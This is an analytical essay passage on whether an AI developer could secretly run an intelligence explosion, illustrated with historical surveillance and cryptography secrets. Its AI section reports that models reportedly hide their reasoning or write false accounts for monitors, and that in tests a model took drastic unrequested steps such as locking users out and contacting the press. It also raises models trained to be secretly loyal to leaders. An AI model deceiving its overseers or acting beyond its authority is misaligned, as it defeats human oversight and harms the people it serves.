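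With a dozen people, however, the chance of exposure within a year is at most about 3 percent at any of these rates. Whoever picked the group would presumably have picked people they trusted, which lowers the leak rate, but these people would also know something much more alarming than the average employee does, which might raise it. There is no data to show which effect is larger. Grimes's formula is therefore good evidence that large secrets get out, but it gives little reassurance that a secret kept by a few people for a short time would.

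### When AI does the work

Until recently, a dozen people could not have done much with a frontier model. The 2025 essay *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* argues that this is about to change. It defines an intelligence explosion as a period in which AI systems do most of the research on better AI systems, so that progress becomes extremely fast. It calls the possibility of a company going through one in secret "somewhat unlikely, but plausible and concerning."

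The argument has two parts. First, AI workers reduce N, so a project that once needed a thousand informed people might need twenty. At the rate from the Axios sources, the chance of exposure within a year is 91 percent with a thousand people and 5 percent with twenty. Second, an employer can watch AI workers more closely than it can watch people. Human staff resent constant surveillance, work worse under it, and go home in the evening. Software does none of these things, has no legal rights, and produces a record of everything it reads and writes.

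The companies' own figures show a lot of automation but no reduction in staff. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) reports that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote 90 percent of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026. Over roughly the period in which AI took over the coding, Anthropic grew from about 940 employees to 5,300. Many of the new employees probably work in sales and other jobs far from research, but so far the company has chosen to hire more people even as each one can do more.

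OpenAI's research organisation uses 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI's research organization runs 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every one workday*. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks on its own. If an agent did as much in a day as a person, which is doubtful, the same work without agents would take about four times as many people. On the same assumption, cutting a project from a thousand people to twenty would take 49 agent-workdays for every human workday. OpenAI also says that people still set priorities and judge results, and those people would understand what the project was for.

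The need for funding also makes it harder to keep the number of people who know small. The essay's middle guess for the cost of an intelligence explosion is $10 billion to $100 billion, and someone has to persuade investors or a government to provide it. Some investors would want to know what they were paying for. A company with large revenue from ordinary products could rely less on outside money by paying for the research from sales.

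The second part of the argument is that AI workers are easier to watch, but the records that make this supervision possible are also evidence against the holder. A human conspirator's memory may be vague and is easy to dispute, whereas a court or a journalist can read in a log what somebody asked a model to do and when. The holder therefore has to choose between knowing what its AI workers are doing and having no record of it.

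The logs may also be less informative than they look. Developers have relied on models to write out their reasoning before they act, but Mills's sources say the most advanced internal models sometimes hide that reasoning or write a false account for whoever is monitoring them. Saini and Wang report that Anthropic's prospectus warns its models could "conceal or manipulate information". A developer that cannot trust what its models write is not supervising them closely, even if it keeps extensive logs.

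AI systems used as workers might also expose the secret. In May 2025 Anthropic published safety tests of its model Claude Opus 4 that included staged cases of serious wrongdoing by the model's users. When the testers gave the model access to a computer's command line and told it to take initiative, it frequently took drastic steps, such as locking users out of systems or emailing the press and the police, although nobody had asked it to report anything. Later that year, *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* (Agrawal et al.) tested a range of models on staged misconduct and found that how often they reported it varied widely between model families. Models reported more often when they were instructed to act morally, and less often when the task was more complicated or came with a detailed workflow.

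We can infer little from either result about a leader's secret project. The wrongdoing in such tests is blatant, while each ordinary research step in a secret project would look innocent on its own. A model can email the police only if it has access to email. A company that trains its own models can also try to remove their tendency to report wrongdoing, or even make them secretly loyal to its leaders, though somebody might notice that training too.

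Accidents may be a greater risk to the holder than leaks. Anthropic's prospectus says that its models have taken harmful actions nobody directed. Mills attributes the 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, to unreleased models. The victims of that attack encountered a hidden model's abilities even though nobody had leaked anything.

One could add AI workers to Grimes's formula. Suppose twenty people each have the leak rate from the Axios sources, and 10,000 AI workers each have one hundredth of that rate. The people would account for about 0.05 expected exposures a year and the AI workers for about 0.24, so adding the AI workers raises the chance of exposure within a year from 5 percent to 25 percent. But the formula assumes that workers act independently, and copies of one model are far from independent. If one copy would report the project in some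 situation, thousands of others probably would too, and if training has made the model keep quiet, adding more copies changes little. The risk therefore depends mostly on how inclined the model is to report the project and only slightly on how many copies are running.

Employees outside the project could still become suspicious, because somebody has to allocate the chips, pay the bills and explain why certain colleagues no longer talk about their work. One reader of the essay's draft also doubted that an established company could reorganise itself around AI workers against its staff's wishes. The author thinks these objections are reasonable but not decisive, since a company can usually offer an ordinary business reason for a reorganisation. Colleagues who notice something odd may therefore learn only that there is a secret, and be unable to tell a journalist what it is.

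### Whether anyone believes the leak

In two of Grimes's own cases, the secret lasted about six years after someone first spoke up, although his model assumes that a single leak is enough to end a secret. Starting in 1992, Frederic Whitehurst wrote hundreds of letters to his superiors at the FBI about unsound forensic work, but the public didn't find out until 1998. People raised ethical questions about the Tuskegee study in the mid-1960s, but it continued until Peter Buxtun's disclosures drew wide attention in 1972. Someone who needs to hide a capability for only a few months could survive a leak like these.

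Warnings about AI are especially easy to dismiss because people in the industry make startling claims all the time. In the essay's example, a researcher posts that the intelligence explosion has begun and that the company's AI can now greatly speed up research. Most readers would take this for hype. The author expects people to be more receptive to a claim that an AI system has already hurt someone.

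Evidence can make an insider's claim much more credible. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that one in fifty dramatic claims by AI insiders is true. A new claim with no evidence then has about a 2 percent chance of being true. If the insider produces a document that is fifty times as likely to exist if the claim were true as if it were false, the chance rises to about 50 percent, which is enough to justify an investigation. If fakes are easy to make, the same document raises the chance much less.

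One commenter on the essay thought that a whistleblower would need outputs from the model, logs of it doing research by itself, or a large amount of internal correspondence. After the discussion, the author became somewhat more optimistic that an insider could make a credible case. The Axios sources were helped by there being several of them, and by the companies' replies. Anthropic's spokesperson did not deny that such models exist, telling Mills that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

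Some capabilities are much easier to prove than others. Mills reports that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem more than 150 years old. Mathematicians can check a proof line by line without trusting the company or knowing anything about the model. But publishing evidence that a model can design a biological weapon, or a working method for breaking into banks, would itself be dangerous. An insider who wants to warn people about such a capability needs to find someone who can examine the evidence in private and whose word the public will accept.

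## What surveillance and security disclosures show

Six government programmes that outsiders eventually exposed test these points better than a formula does. Investigators, reporters or courts later obtained internal papers on most of them, so we know roughly who was in on the secret and what ended it. American agencies took part in all six, partly because secret programmes are more likely to be exposed in the United States, which has an unusually free press and a Congress that sometimes investigates its spies. The cases may therefore be a poor guide to countries that have neither.

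| Programme | What was hidden, and from whom | How many knew | How long it stayed hidden | What exposed it | What changed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAMROCK | Army and later NSA copying of international telegrams; hidden from the senders and nearly all of Congress | At first two or three people per company; later many NSA staff, though only three were responsible for it | 30 years (1945–75) | A Senate inquiry that found a passing mention in CIA papers | The programme had already ended; a 1978 law regulated intelligence wiretaps |
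| COINTELPRO | FBI operations to disrupt political groups; hidden from the groups and the public | No count; agents in dozens of field offices | 15 years (1956–71) | A burglary, then a reporter's lawsuit | The FBI ended it within two months |
| Stellar Wind | NSA surveillance without court orders; hidden from the public, most of Congress and most judges of the surveillance court | About 3,000 over the programme's life | 4 years (2001–05) | Insiders who spoke to the *New York Times* | Judges and Congress authorised most of it |
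| Programmes in the Snowden documents | Bulk collection of Americans' phone records, PRISM and much else; hidden from the public and most foreign governments | No count; probably thousands | Up to 12 years (2001–13) | A contractor who copied the files | Congress ended the bulk phone collection; PRISM continued |
| Crypto AG | CIA and West German ownership of a cipher-machine maker; hidden from its customers and nearly all its staff | A few executives, plus officials in several countries | 50 years (1970–2020) | Internal histories that reached reporters | The company had already closed; Switzerland held an inquiry |
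| Dual_EC_DRBG | A probable NSA back door in a random-number standard; hidden from its users | Unknown | 1 year until public suspicion, 7 until documents supported it (2006–13) | Published mathematics, then the Snowden documents | The standards agency withdrew it |

### SHAMROCK

During the Second World War, American censors could read every international telegram, and they gave military intelligence the foreign ones of interest. In August 1945 the Army sent two men to New York to ask the telegraph companies to continue this access in peacetime. *National Security Agency Surveillance Affecting Americans*, part of the final report of the Church Committee, the Senate committee that investigated the intelligence agencies in 1975 and 1976, describes the talks. An official at ITT refused outright. The men then persuaded Western Union, went back to ITT, and suggested to a vice president that his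 company would not want to be the only one refusing. The companies' lawyers all advised against taking part, but the executives agreed as long as the Attorney General would protect them.

The NSA inherited the arrangement when President Truman created the agency in 1952 and continued it for another 23 years, largely out of habit. Louis Tordella, the agency's deputy director from 1958 to 1974, told investigators that he sometimes heard nothing about the arrangement for years. In 1968 a vice president of Western Union International came across an NSA microfilm machine in his company's transmission room. The courier who collected the film said he didn't know the basis for the arrangement or what happened to the film.

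In the 1950s the NSA received the telegrams on microfilm and paper tape, and there were far too many to search by content. When RCA Global switched to magnetic tape in the early 1960s, the NSA could sort its telegrams by computer and pick out those of particular people. By 1973 its watch list included 600 Americans, some of them opponents of the Vietnam War. The companies apparently believed throughout that the NSA was extracting only foreign messages, and they never asked. So the few employees who knew about SHAMROCK apparently did not know that the NSA was also picking out Americans' messages, which later caused the scandal.

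In *Unlucky SHAMROCK*, Britt Snider describes how he found the programme as a young lawyer on the committee's staff. He and a colleague started with almost nothing. The two Senate committees that funded the NSA each had one staff member cleared to know about it, and neither had heard of any abuses. Retired NSA employees were willing to talk, but their worst complaints were about parking spaces and colleagues who cheated on their hours. Snider concluded that the agency kept its operations so separate that only the right person could have helped.

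The committee's breakthrough came from CIA papers. In 1973 the CIA's director had told employees to report anything improper the agency might have done, and their recollections filled about 800 pages. The committee received a copy in May 1975. Two passages mentioned the NSA, one of them about a New York office that the CIA had provided for copying telegrams. The NSA avoided Snider's questions until August, when the *New York Times* printed part of the story. By then the Secretary of Defense had shut SHAMROCK down.

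In November 1975 the committee published its findings, believing it had exhausted its sources. Four months later the NSA produced a file that a lower-level employee had been holding. It contained the Army's account of the 1945 negotiations. Nine more documents turned up in the National Archives the following month. Snider found the timing highly suspicious, but he could not pursue it because the committee was about to close.

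### COINTELPRO

COINTELPRO was the FBI's name for a series of covert operations against groups it considered subversive. It began with the Communist Party in 1956 and later took in civil rights organisations, the Ku Klux Klan and the student left. Agents sent anonymous letters, planted false stories in newspapers and used informers to start quarrels. Many of the targets suspected something of the kind but could not prove it. Eddington, a policy analyst at the Cato Institute, says that William Davidon, a physics professor active in the antiwar movement, decided that the only way to prove the FBI was breaking the law was to steal its records.

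On 8 March 1971 Davidon and seven others burgled the FBI's small office in Media, Pennsylvania. HeinOnline's *COINTELPRO* (2026) says they took more than 1,000 documents, which they mailed anonymously to newspapers over the following weeks. Coffee or Die, a military magazine, reports that the FBI put thousands of men on the case. The bureau never identified a suspect. J. Edgar Hoover, its director, ended COINTELPRO on 28 April.

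The burglary turned COINTELPRO from a deep secret into a shallow one, because outsiders now knew its name, which appeared on a cover sheet among the stolen papers, but not what it was. Ujasusi's *How Eight American Civilians Broke Into the FBI* says that the NBC reporter Carl Stern saw this sheet in March 1972, asked the FBI for documents about the programme, and sued when it refused. He won, and in 1973, about two years after the programme had ended, the FBI released papers describing efforts to "disrupt, misdirect and otherwise neutralise" Black activist organisations.

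### Stellar Wind and the Snowden documents

On 4 October 2001, three weeks after the September 11 attacks, President George W. Bush authorised the NSA to collect communications without court approval. Under the programme, known inside the government as Stellar Wind, the NSA listened to calls and read emails between the United States and other countries when it suspected a link to terrorism. It also collected bulk records of who had contacted whom, including the domestic calls of people it did not suspect of anything. A 1978 law, passed after the Church Committee's investigation, had set up a special court to approve intelligence wiretaps inside the country, but until January 2006 the presiding judge was the only member of that court who knew of the programme. According to a draft history by the NSA's inspector general, roughly 3,000 people had been cleared to know about it by the time it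 ended in 2007.

Some of those people objected. In March 2004 the leaders of the Justice Department refused to certify part of the programme as lawful and prepared to resign. Bush then changed the programme. The public heard nothing about this at the time.

James Risen and Eric Lichtblau of the *New York Times* had much of the story that autumn. Officials told the paper's editors that publishing it would help terrorists, and the editors held it for more than a year. The paper published it on 16 December 2005, when Risen was about to publish the same material in a book. The article was mainly about eavesdropping and contained little about the bulk records, which stayed officially secret for another seven and a half years.

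In June 2013 *The Guardian* published a secret court order requiring a Verizon company to give the NSA daily records of all its customers' calls. Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, had copied the order and a very large number of other files, some of which described the internet surveillance programme PRISM and operations against allied leaders.

The published order made a practical difference in court. In February 2013, the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to NSA surveillance because the plaintiffs could not show that the agency had intercepted their communications. After the order was published in June, the American Civil Liberties Union could point to it as covering its own phone company. In 2015, a federal appeals court held that Congress had never authorised the bulk collection of phone records.

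### Crypto AG

Crypto AG was a Swiss company that sold cipher machines, which scramble messages so that only the intended recipient can read them. Its founder, Boris Hagelin, was a friend of the American codebreaker William Friedman. The National Security Archive (2020), a research library that has published papers from Friedman's collection, traces their arrangement to a "gentlemen's understanding" in 1951. Hagelin agreed to sell his best machines only to countries approved by the United States. In 1967 the company released an electronic model whose inner workings the NSA had designed.

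*The intelligence coup of the century* (Greg Miller, 2020) draws on internal CIA and BND histories to report that the CIA and the BND, West Germany's intelligence service, bought the company in 1970 for about $5.75 million. A law firm in Liechtenstein hid the purchase behind shell companies, and only one member of the new board knew who the owners were. The company sold machines to more than 120 countries, making secure ones for friendly governments and weakened ones for everyone else. In the 1980s, around 40 percent of the foreign government messages that the NSA decoded came from these machines.

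Inside the company, the owners worried most about the engineers, whose job required them to look for weaknesses. Peter Frutiger worked out that Crypto was cooperating with German intelligence and apparently repaired Syria's machines on his own initiative. The NSA complained that Syrian messages had become unreadable, and in 1977 the chief executive fired Frutiger. The CIA was furious because it would have preferred to keep him quiet on the payroll. The next year the company hired Mengia Caflisch, whom NSA officials considered "too bright to remain unwitting." She soon designed an algorithm that the NSA feared it could not break, and the company built 50 machines with it before managers noticed.

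After that, the agencies recruited a respected Swedish mathematician, Kjell-Ove Widman, to supply designs with better-disguised weaknesses. His reputation discouraged colleagues from arguing. The chief executive also told some of the researchers that the company was not entirely free to act. They took this to mean that the German government had imposed restrictions, and most stopped asking questions. Their guess was partly right and they could accept it, but they never learned who owned the company.

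### Dual_EC_DRBG

Outsiders found the weakness in Dual_EC_DRBG without help from any insider. Encryption depends on random numbers. A computer usually gets them from a generator, a procedure that turns a secret number into a long stream of digits that look random. Anyone who can predict the stream can work out the keys made from it. In 2006 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets technical standards for the American government, approved four generators. The NSA had promoted one of them, Dual_EC_DRBG, although it was far slower than the others.

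The standard included two constants, P and Q, with no explanation of how the NSA had chosen them. Both are points on an elliptic curve, a curve whose points can be added together and so multiplied by whole numbers. Multiplying a point by a number is easy, but given two points on a suitable curve, nobody knows a practical way to find the number that turns one into the other.

At each step, the generator multiplies both constants by its current secret number, s. It publishes most of the digits of one coordinate of sQ as its output, and it uses sP to make the next secret number. Suppose that somebody knows a number d for which P = dQ. That person can multiply the output point by d:

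d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP

This gives the next secret number, and with it everything the generator will produce from then on.

Ordinary numbers make this easier to see. Let Q be 5 and P be 15, so that d is 3. If s is 7, the generator publishes 35 and makes its next secret number from 105. An eavesdropper who knows d can multiply 35 by 3 to get 105 without learning s. Anybody can see that 15 is three times 5, but on the curve nobody can find d from P and Q. The person who chose the constants, however, could have picked d first and calculated one constant from the other.

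Microsoft cryptographers Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson explained this in a short conference talk in August 2007. The generator leaves out 16 of the 256 binary digits in each output, so an eavesdropper has to try about 65,000 possibilities, which takes a computer very little time. They tested the attack with their own constant, for which they knew d, and 32 bytes of output were enough to predict the rest. They did not claim that anyone knew d for the official constants. Mathematical analysis of the published standard could show that a back door was possible, but not whether the NSA knew d.

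In September 2013, newspapers reported from the Snowden documents that the NSA had been working to weaken encryption standards, and the *New York Times* linked the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG to the effort. Within days, NIST advised people to stop using the generator, and it later removed it from the standard. Nobody outside the NSA has ever produced d, the secret number that would let its holder predict the generator's output, so the case against the agency is still circumstantial, though few cryptographers doubt it.

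### Warnings that changed little

In several of these cases, someone had published much of the secret years before the disclosure that people remember. In December 1995 the *Baltimore Sun* reported that the NSA had rigged Crypto AG's machines, and described a meeting in the 1970s at which NSA staff posed as consultants. According to a summary of the newspaper's follow-up story, *Balto Sun Followup* (1995), the company called the charges "Pure Invention" and "old hearsay".

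As the company said, the rumours were old. After the Falklands War of 1982, Argentina accused Crypto of betraying Argentine messages. Widman flew to Buenos Aires and told the Argentines that the NSA had probably broken a different, outdated device, and they kept buying from the company. In 1992 Iran arrested one of Crypto's salesmen, Hans Buehler, who knew nothing about the rigging, and held him for nine months. After Buehler began talking to Swiss reporters, the company's chief executive went on television and denied charges that he knew were true. The CIA history says this denial may have saved the programme. At least six countries suspended or cancelled their contracts, but Iran resumed buying almost immediately.

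Specialists had known about the rigging for decades. When the full story came out, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2020) wrote in *Crypto AG Was Owned by the CIA* that it was "not new news", and one of his readers replied that the ownership was the new part. The customers who stayed may have doubted the reports, lacked the expertise to check their machines, or never got round to replacing them. Miller's sources say that this kind of inertia kept the intelligence coming well into the 2000s.

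Something similar happened with phone records. *USA Today* reported in May 2006 that the NSA was building a huge database of Americans' calls with help from the phone companies. Two companies disputed parts of the story, and the newspaper soon said it could not confirm that they had contracts with the NSA. The government did not officially acknowledge the programme until Snowden's leak seven years later. Cryptographers' warnings about Dual_EC_DRBG also had limited effect. The security firm RSA kept the algorithm as the default random number generator in one of its products until September 2013, six years after the Microsoft talk.

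An analyst looking for a hidden capability should therefore check old accusations as well as wait for new ones. But many accusations are false, and the true ones are much easier to pick out afterwards. The true ones each included a specific, checkable detail, such as the names of the NSA visitors in the minutes of a meeting or two unexplained constants in a public document.

### Overseers who could not speak

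At least a few legislators or judges knew about most of the American programmes. In 1948 the Secretary of Defense, James Forrestal, tried to get Congress to legalise SHAMROCK, and officials told the chairmen of the House and Senate Judiciary committees about the arrangement with the telegraph companies. The Senate committee approved an amendment in a closed session, though not unanimously, and let the chairman decide whether to send it to the full Senate. A Defense Department representative told him that the department did not want a public debate. The bill went no further, and the copying continued for 27 years.

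Officials briefed a few congressional leaders on Stellar Wind. After one briefing in July 2003, Senator Jay Rockefeller wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney by hand because he was not allowed to have his staff type the letter. He said he was neither a technician nor a lawyer, and that he could not fully evaluate what he had heard without consulting others. He kept a copy so he could later prove he had raised concerns. The letter had no apparent effect on the programme.

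Senator Ron Wyden, a member of the Intelligence Committee, warned in 2011 that Americans would be stunned and angry to learn how the government was interpreting one of its surveillance laws, but he could not tell them what the interpretation was. At a public hearing in March 2013, he asked James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper answered, "No, sir," and then, "Not wittingly." Wyden knew this was false, but he could not correct it publicly without revealing classified information.

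Members of Congress can legally reveal a secret programme in the chamber, because the Constitution protects them from prosecution for what they say there. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel read part of the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, into the record of a subcommittee. But a member who does this can expect to lose access to secrets and perhaps a committee seat. Members may also stay silent because they believe the programme is protecting people. The Church Committee instead voted as a body to publish its SHAMROCK report over President Ford's objections. Snider knew of no other case in which a congressional committee had done this. The committee had its own staff and documents, and several senators doubted that disclosing a programme that had already ended could do much damage.

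Pozen's point that it matters who knows a secret should be extended to what those people can do with the knowledge. Briefing three senators makes a secret shallower on paper, but it adds little restraint if they cannot take notes, ask an expert or tell their colleagues. It may even help the holder, who can later say that Congress knew. Someone who hears that the overseers of a secret programme "have been informed" should ask what they can do about it.

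### What exposure ended and what it did not

Agencies often kept most of their power after their secret programs were exposed. The government began getting legal approval for parts of Stellar Wind in 2004, when the surveillance court approved the bulk collection of internet records, and continued after the program was disclosed in December 2005. The court approved the bulk collection of phone records in 2006. In 2008 Congress passed a law that let the NSA collect foreigners' communications from American companies without individual warrants and protected phone companies from lawsuits over their earlier help. Snowden exposed PRISM, which ran under this law, in 2013, and Congress renewed the law in 2018 and 2024.

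Defenders of the NSA can reasonably say that this is how oversight is meant to work. The public learned of a programme, and its representatives debated it and kept most of it, subject to judges and written rules. Those rules did constrain the agency. Critics reply that Congress was deciding whether to take away something the intelligence agencies already had and said they could not do without, which is different from deciding whether to create it. Both descriptions seem right, but the second is more troubling for anyone worried about a hidden capability, because a holder who expects approval later has a reason to build the capability before asking for it.

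Congress banned the bulk phone programme in June 2015, two years after Snowden's leak, and the NSA stopped collecting the records that November. Under the replacement system, phone companies kept the records and the NSA could request some of them. The NSA gave up that system in 2019 after it had technical problems and produced little benefit. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, had reviewed the original programme in 2014 and found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the records had made a concrete difference to the outcome of an investigation.

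COINTELPRO and SHAMROCK ended much faster because the officials in charge ordered an end to both. By then, the programs had little value to them compared with the embarrassment they could cause. The FBI kept its agents, informers and files, and the NSA could still intercept messages in other ways. Dual_EC_DRBG is different because the advantage depended on other people's choices. Once users switched to another generator, the key was useless against their new messages, whatever Congress or the NSA wanted.

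Responses to disclosures were also slow when they needed new legislation. Congress took two and a half years to pass the 2008 law and two years to ban bulk phone collection. The holder was not gaining strength quickly enough in either case for the delay to change the outcome. If a hidden capability were growing fast, a two-year delay after disclosure could matter more than the secrecy before it.

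### Whether any of these advantages amounted to dominance

None of the six programmes gave its holder anything close to a decisive strategic advantage. Crypto AG probably gave the largest lead over other governments. During the Iran–Iraq war, American codebreakers could read 80 to 90 percent of the Iranian messages they intercepted from the company's machines. When Iran held 52 Americans hostage from 1979, the head of the NSA could answer about 85 percent of President Carter's questions about how Iran's leaders were reacting. This intelligence could help Carter negotiate, but it gave him no way to force a settlement, and Iran kept the hostages for 444 days.

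The Soviet Union and China, the most important rivals of the United States, suspected that Crypto had ties to the West and never bought its machines. The programme therefore worked best against countries that could not have challenged the United States anyway. It also lost value as customers found other options, because the CIA had bought control of only one supplier. By the 1990s strong encryption was spreading in software, and Crypto would have gone bankrupt without American money.

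In SHAMROCK, the limit was how much the NSA's analysts could read. The agency received most of the telegrams leaving the country, but in the program's last years its analysts examined about 150,000 a month. The official who first briefed Snider said they were too busy with foreign messages to look at Americans' telegrams. This limit would be much weaker for an agency with computers that could read everything.

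COINTELPRO came closest to using secrecy for power at home. The FBI damaged organisations, careers and marriages, and Hoover stayed in office until he died in 1972. But the programme did not stop the civil rights movement or the protests against the Vietnam War. Courts, newspapers and elected officials remained outside Hoover's control, even if many of them were afraid of him. About five years after the burglary that exposed the programme, the Senate published a detailed account of it.

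This record is reassuring about surveillance but less informative about other capabilities. The people running these programmes mostly wanted information, and their governments were already powerful by other means. None of the programmes could have improved itself or done the work of an army. The cases show that a secret lead in intelligence gathering can last for decades without leading to dominance, but they don't show whether a lead in a more useful capability would lead to it.

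### Whether secrets now last less long

Peter Swire's *The Declining Half-Life of Secrets* (2015) argues that governments can no longer count on keeping a secret for 25 or 50 years. Swire, a law professor, served on the panel that reviewed the NSA's programmes for President Obama after the Snowden leak. In a preview of the paper for Just Security, he gives three reasons for the change.

First, technology has made secrets harder to keep. A leaker once needed a newspaper to publish a document, and officials could ask the editors to wait, as they did with Stellar Wind. Now anyone can put thousands of files online. Outsiders can also combine small clues more easily, as amateur astronomers have done to track spy satellites. *Defining a New Paradigm for Government Secrecy*, a 2015 RAND commentary, notes that when secrets existed on paper, the government could number the copies of the most sensitive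 ones and lock them in safes.

Swire's second reason is that intelligence agencies increasingly depend on technologists and contractors who don't expect to stay for life and often distrust secrecy. None of the intelligence officials he spoke to considered Snowden a whistleblower, but a leader at a large Silicon Valley company guessed that more than 90 percent of its employees would. His third reason is that the NSA's methods have changed. It used to listen to Soviet signals from a distance, which left no trace on the target. Now it often has to break into equipment, which the victim may detect. Ordinary citizens use the same kind of equipment, which gives insiders a stronger reason to object.

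He concludes that officials should apply a "front-page test" by asking how a programme would look in the newspapers. This is good advice for an agency that will still answer to voters when the programme becomes public, but it would not deter someone who expected to be beyond anyone's control by then.

The effect of a shorter half-life also depends on how long the secret has to last. Swire does not estimate a half-life, but suppose that it has fallen from 25 years to 5. The chance that a secret survives for ten years then drops from 76 percent to 25 percent, while the chance that it survives for one year drops only from 97 percent to 87 percent. Even a decline this large would offer little protection against a plan that needed secrecy for a few months.

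The six cases are only weak evidence for Swire, because comparing older and newer programmes that have been exposed would show a decline even if nothing had changed. The three that began by 1970 stayed hidden for an average of about 32 years, and the three that began after 2000 for about 8, counting the Snowden programmes as 12 years and Dual_EC_DRBG as 7. If secrets had always been equally likely to last any whole number of years from 1 to 50, outsiders would have known by 2015 about every programme that began in 1945, and the average would have been 25.5 years. Of the programmes that began in 2001, 72 percent would still have been secret, and the rest would have come out within 14 years, after an average of 7.5.

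The Crypto AG case should add to the doubt. The CIA still owned the company when Swire published his paper, and its ownership stayed secret for another five years. Swire's reasons for expecting more leaks are plausible, but nobody has measured the decline in how long secrets last, and a count of exposed programmes cannot measure it.

Every conclusion drawn from these cases has the same problem, because historians can only study secrets that came out. The exposed programmes themselves provide some evidence of what is missing. Miller reports that the CIA secretly bought a second encryption company and supported a third, but the documents he obtained gave no details of either. The chairman of the Church Committee told the Senate hearing in November 1975 that the telegraph companies had decided at the outset not to keep any documents about SHAMROCK. At Crypto, a CIA officer posing as a historian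 went through Hagelin's office and removed the incriminating papers.

Secrets that governments release by choice can slightly offset the bias of relying on leaked ones. Britain's wartime codebreaking and its secret invention of public-key cryptography both stayed hidden for more than twenty years. But governments normally release a secret once it has become harmless, so we can learn very little from these examples about secrets that are still useful to their holders.

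## How soon others find the same thing

Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, kept its invention of public-key cryptography secret for 27 years, but it had the invention to itself for at most seven. By 1977 American academics had independently found and published the same methods. GCHQ hid the fact that it had been first for another twenty years, though the methods no longer gave it an advantage. A holder can therefore keep a capability perfectly secret and still lose exclusive access to it, because other people are working on the same problem.

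### Two secrets that mathematicians found again

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key, and distributing these keys was a constant problem for the armed forces. Ellis recalls in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that everyone at GCHQ, including him, thought secret messages were obviously impossible without a shared key. Then he came across a 1944 Bell Telephone report that proposed securing phone calls by having the receiver add noise to the line and subtract it at his own end. An eavesdropper would hear only noise, even though the caller and receiver had shared no secret beforehand. Ellis worked out one night that written messages could in principle be protected in a similar way, and he circulated a proof inside GCHQ in January 1970.

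His colleagues Clifford Cocks and Malcolm Williamson turned the proof into usable methods. In Williamson's, the simplest, two people openly agree on two numbers, say 5 and 23. One picks a secret number, 6, and sends the remainder when 5⁶ is divided by 23, which is 8. The other picks 15 and sends the remainder for 5¹⁵, which is 19. Each then raises the number they received to the power of their own secret number and takes the remainder again. Both get 2, which they can use as a key. When the numbers are hundreds of digits long, nobody knows a practical way for an eavesdropper to work out the key. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published essentially this method in November 1976.

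IBM kept the other secret. Around 1974 its engineers designed a cipher that the American government adopted in 1977 as the Data Encryption Standard, or DES. Coppersmith (1994), in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, discloses that the design team, to which he belonged, already knew a powerful way of attacking ciphers, now called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker obtains encryptions of pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way. DES mixes the key into the message with an operation (⊕) that cancels out when one compares two messages:

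(a ⊕ k) ⊕ (b ⊕ k) = a ⊕ b

The key k cancels out, so the attacker can follow the difference between the messages through the cipher without knowing it. Certain input differences produce certain output differences more often than chance, and with enough pairs the attacker can use these patterns to recover the key.

IBM built DES to resist this attack. After discussions with the NSA, it did not publish its reasons for the design, because they would have revealed the technique. Outsiders noticed the omission, and many wrongly suspected a hidden weakness. Coppersmith has an interest in defending his cipher, but the published attacks support him. The best one he cites needs about 160 trillion messages chosen by the attacker.

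Academics reached the technique in steps. The Dutch cryptographer Bert den Boer used some of its ideas to attack a Japanese cipher in 1988. Adi Shamir demonstrated an attack on a shortened DES in 1989 without explaining how it worked. Sean Murphy published a version of the technique in 1990. *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems* (Biham and Shamir, 1990) presented another, which could break a half-length DES in a few minutes on a personal computer.

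| Discovery | Known in secret by | Published | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof that people can encrypt without sharing a key first | January 1970 | June 1976 | About 6 years |
| The method now called RSA | November 1973 | April 1977 | About 3½ years |
| The method now called Diffie–Hellman | August 1976, though Williamson thought of it well before | November 1976 | At least 3 months |
| Differential cryptanalysis | 1974 | 1990 | About 16 years |

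GCHQ apparently did little with its lead. *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* (Schneier 1998) argues that GCHQ's cryptographers never saw what the discovery was for, because military units already trust their superiors and get their keys from them. That goes a little too far, since Ellis says he started from the problem of managing keys. But his account does not mention digital signatures, which let anybody check who wrote a message, and he acknowledges that GCHQ did not anticipate one family of published methods. The larger group of researchers who later worked on the idea in the open found more uses for it than GCHQ's small, closed group had.

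### What zero-days show about rates

Two cases are too few to estimate a rate of independent discovery. Zero-days provide better evidence because many people look for them and the dates are sometimes recorded. The best figures come from *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND study of 207 exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to break into a machine. A private group, code-named BUSBY, developed nearly all of them between 2002 and 2016 and gave RAND access to its records. By March 2016, other people had found and disclosed the flaws used by a little over a third of the exploits.

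For 127 of the exploits, Ablon and Bogart could estimate how long a flaw stays out of public view after BUSBY finds it. The average was 6.9 years, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.4 to 8.8. A quarter of the flaws became public within a year and a half, and another quarter stayed out of public view for more than nine and a half years. Neither the type of flaw nor the kind of software made a statistically significant difference, although the sample was too small to rule one out.

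The 6.9 years rest on a constant yearly risk, as in Grimes's formula for leaks. The chance that a flaw is still secret after t years is

S(t) = exp(−rt)

where r is the yearly rate of discovery and the average life is 1/r. An average of 6.9 years makes r about 0.145. That would mean others find about 13.5 percent of the flaws in the first year. But the study's other headline figure is that outsiders find only about 5.7 percent of a stockpile in a year, which would make r about 0.059 and the average life 17 years.

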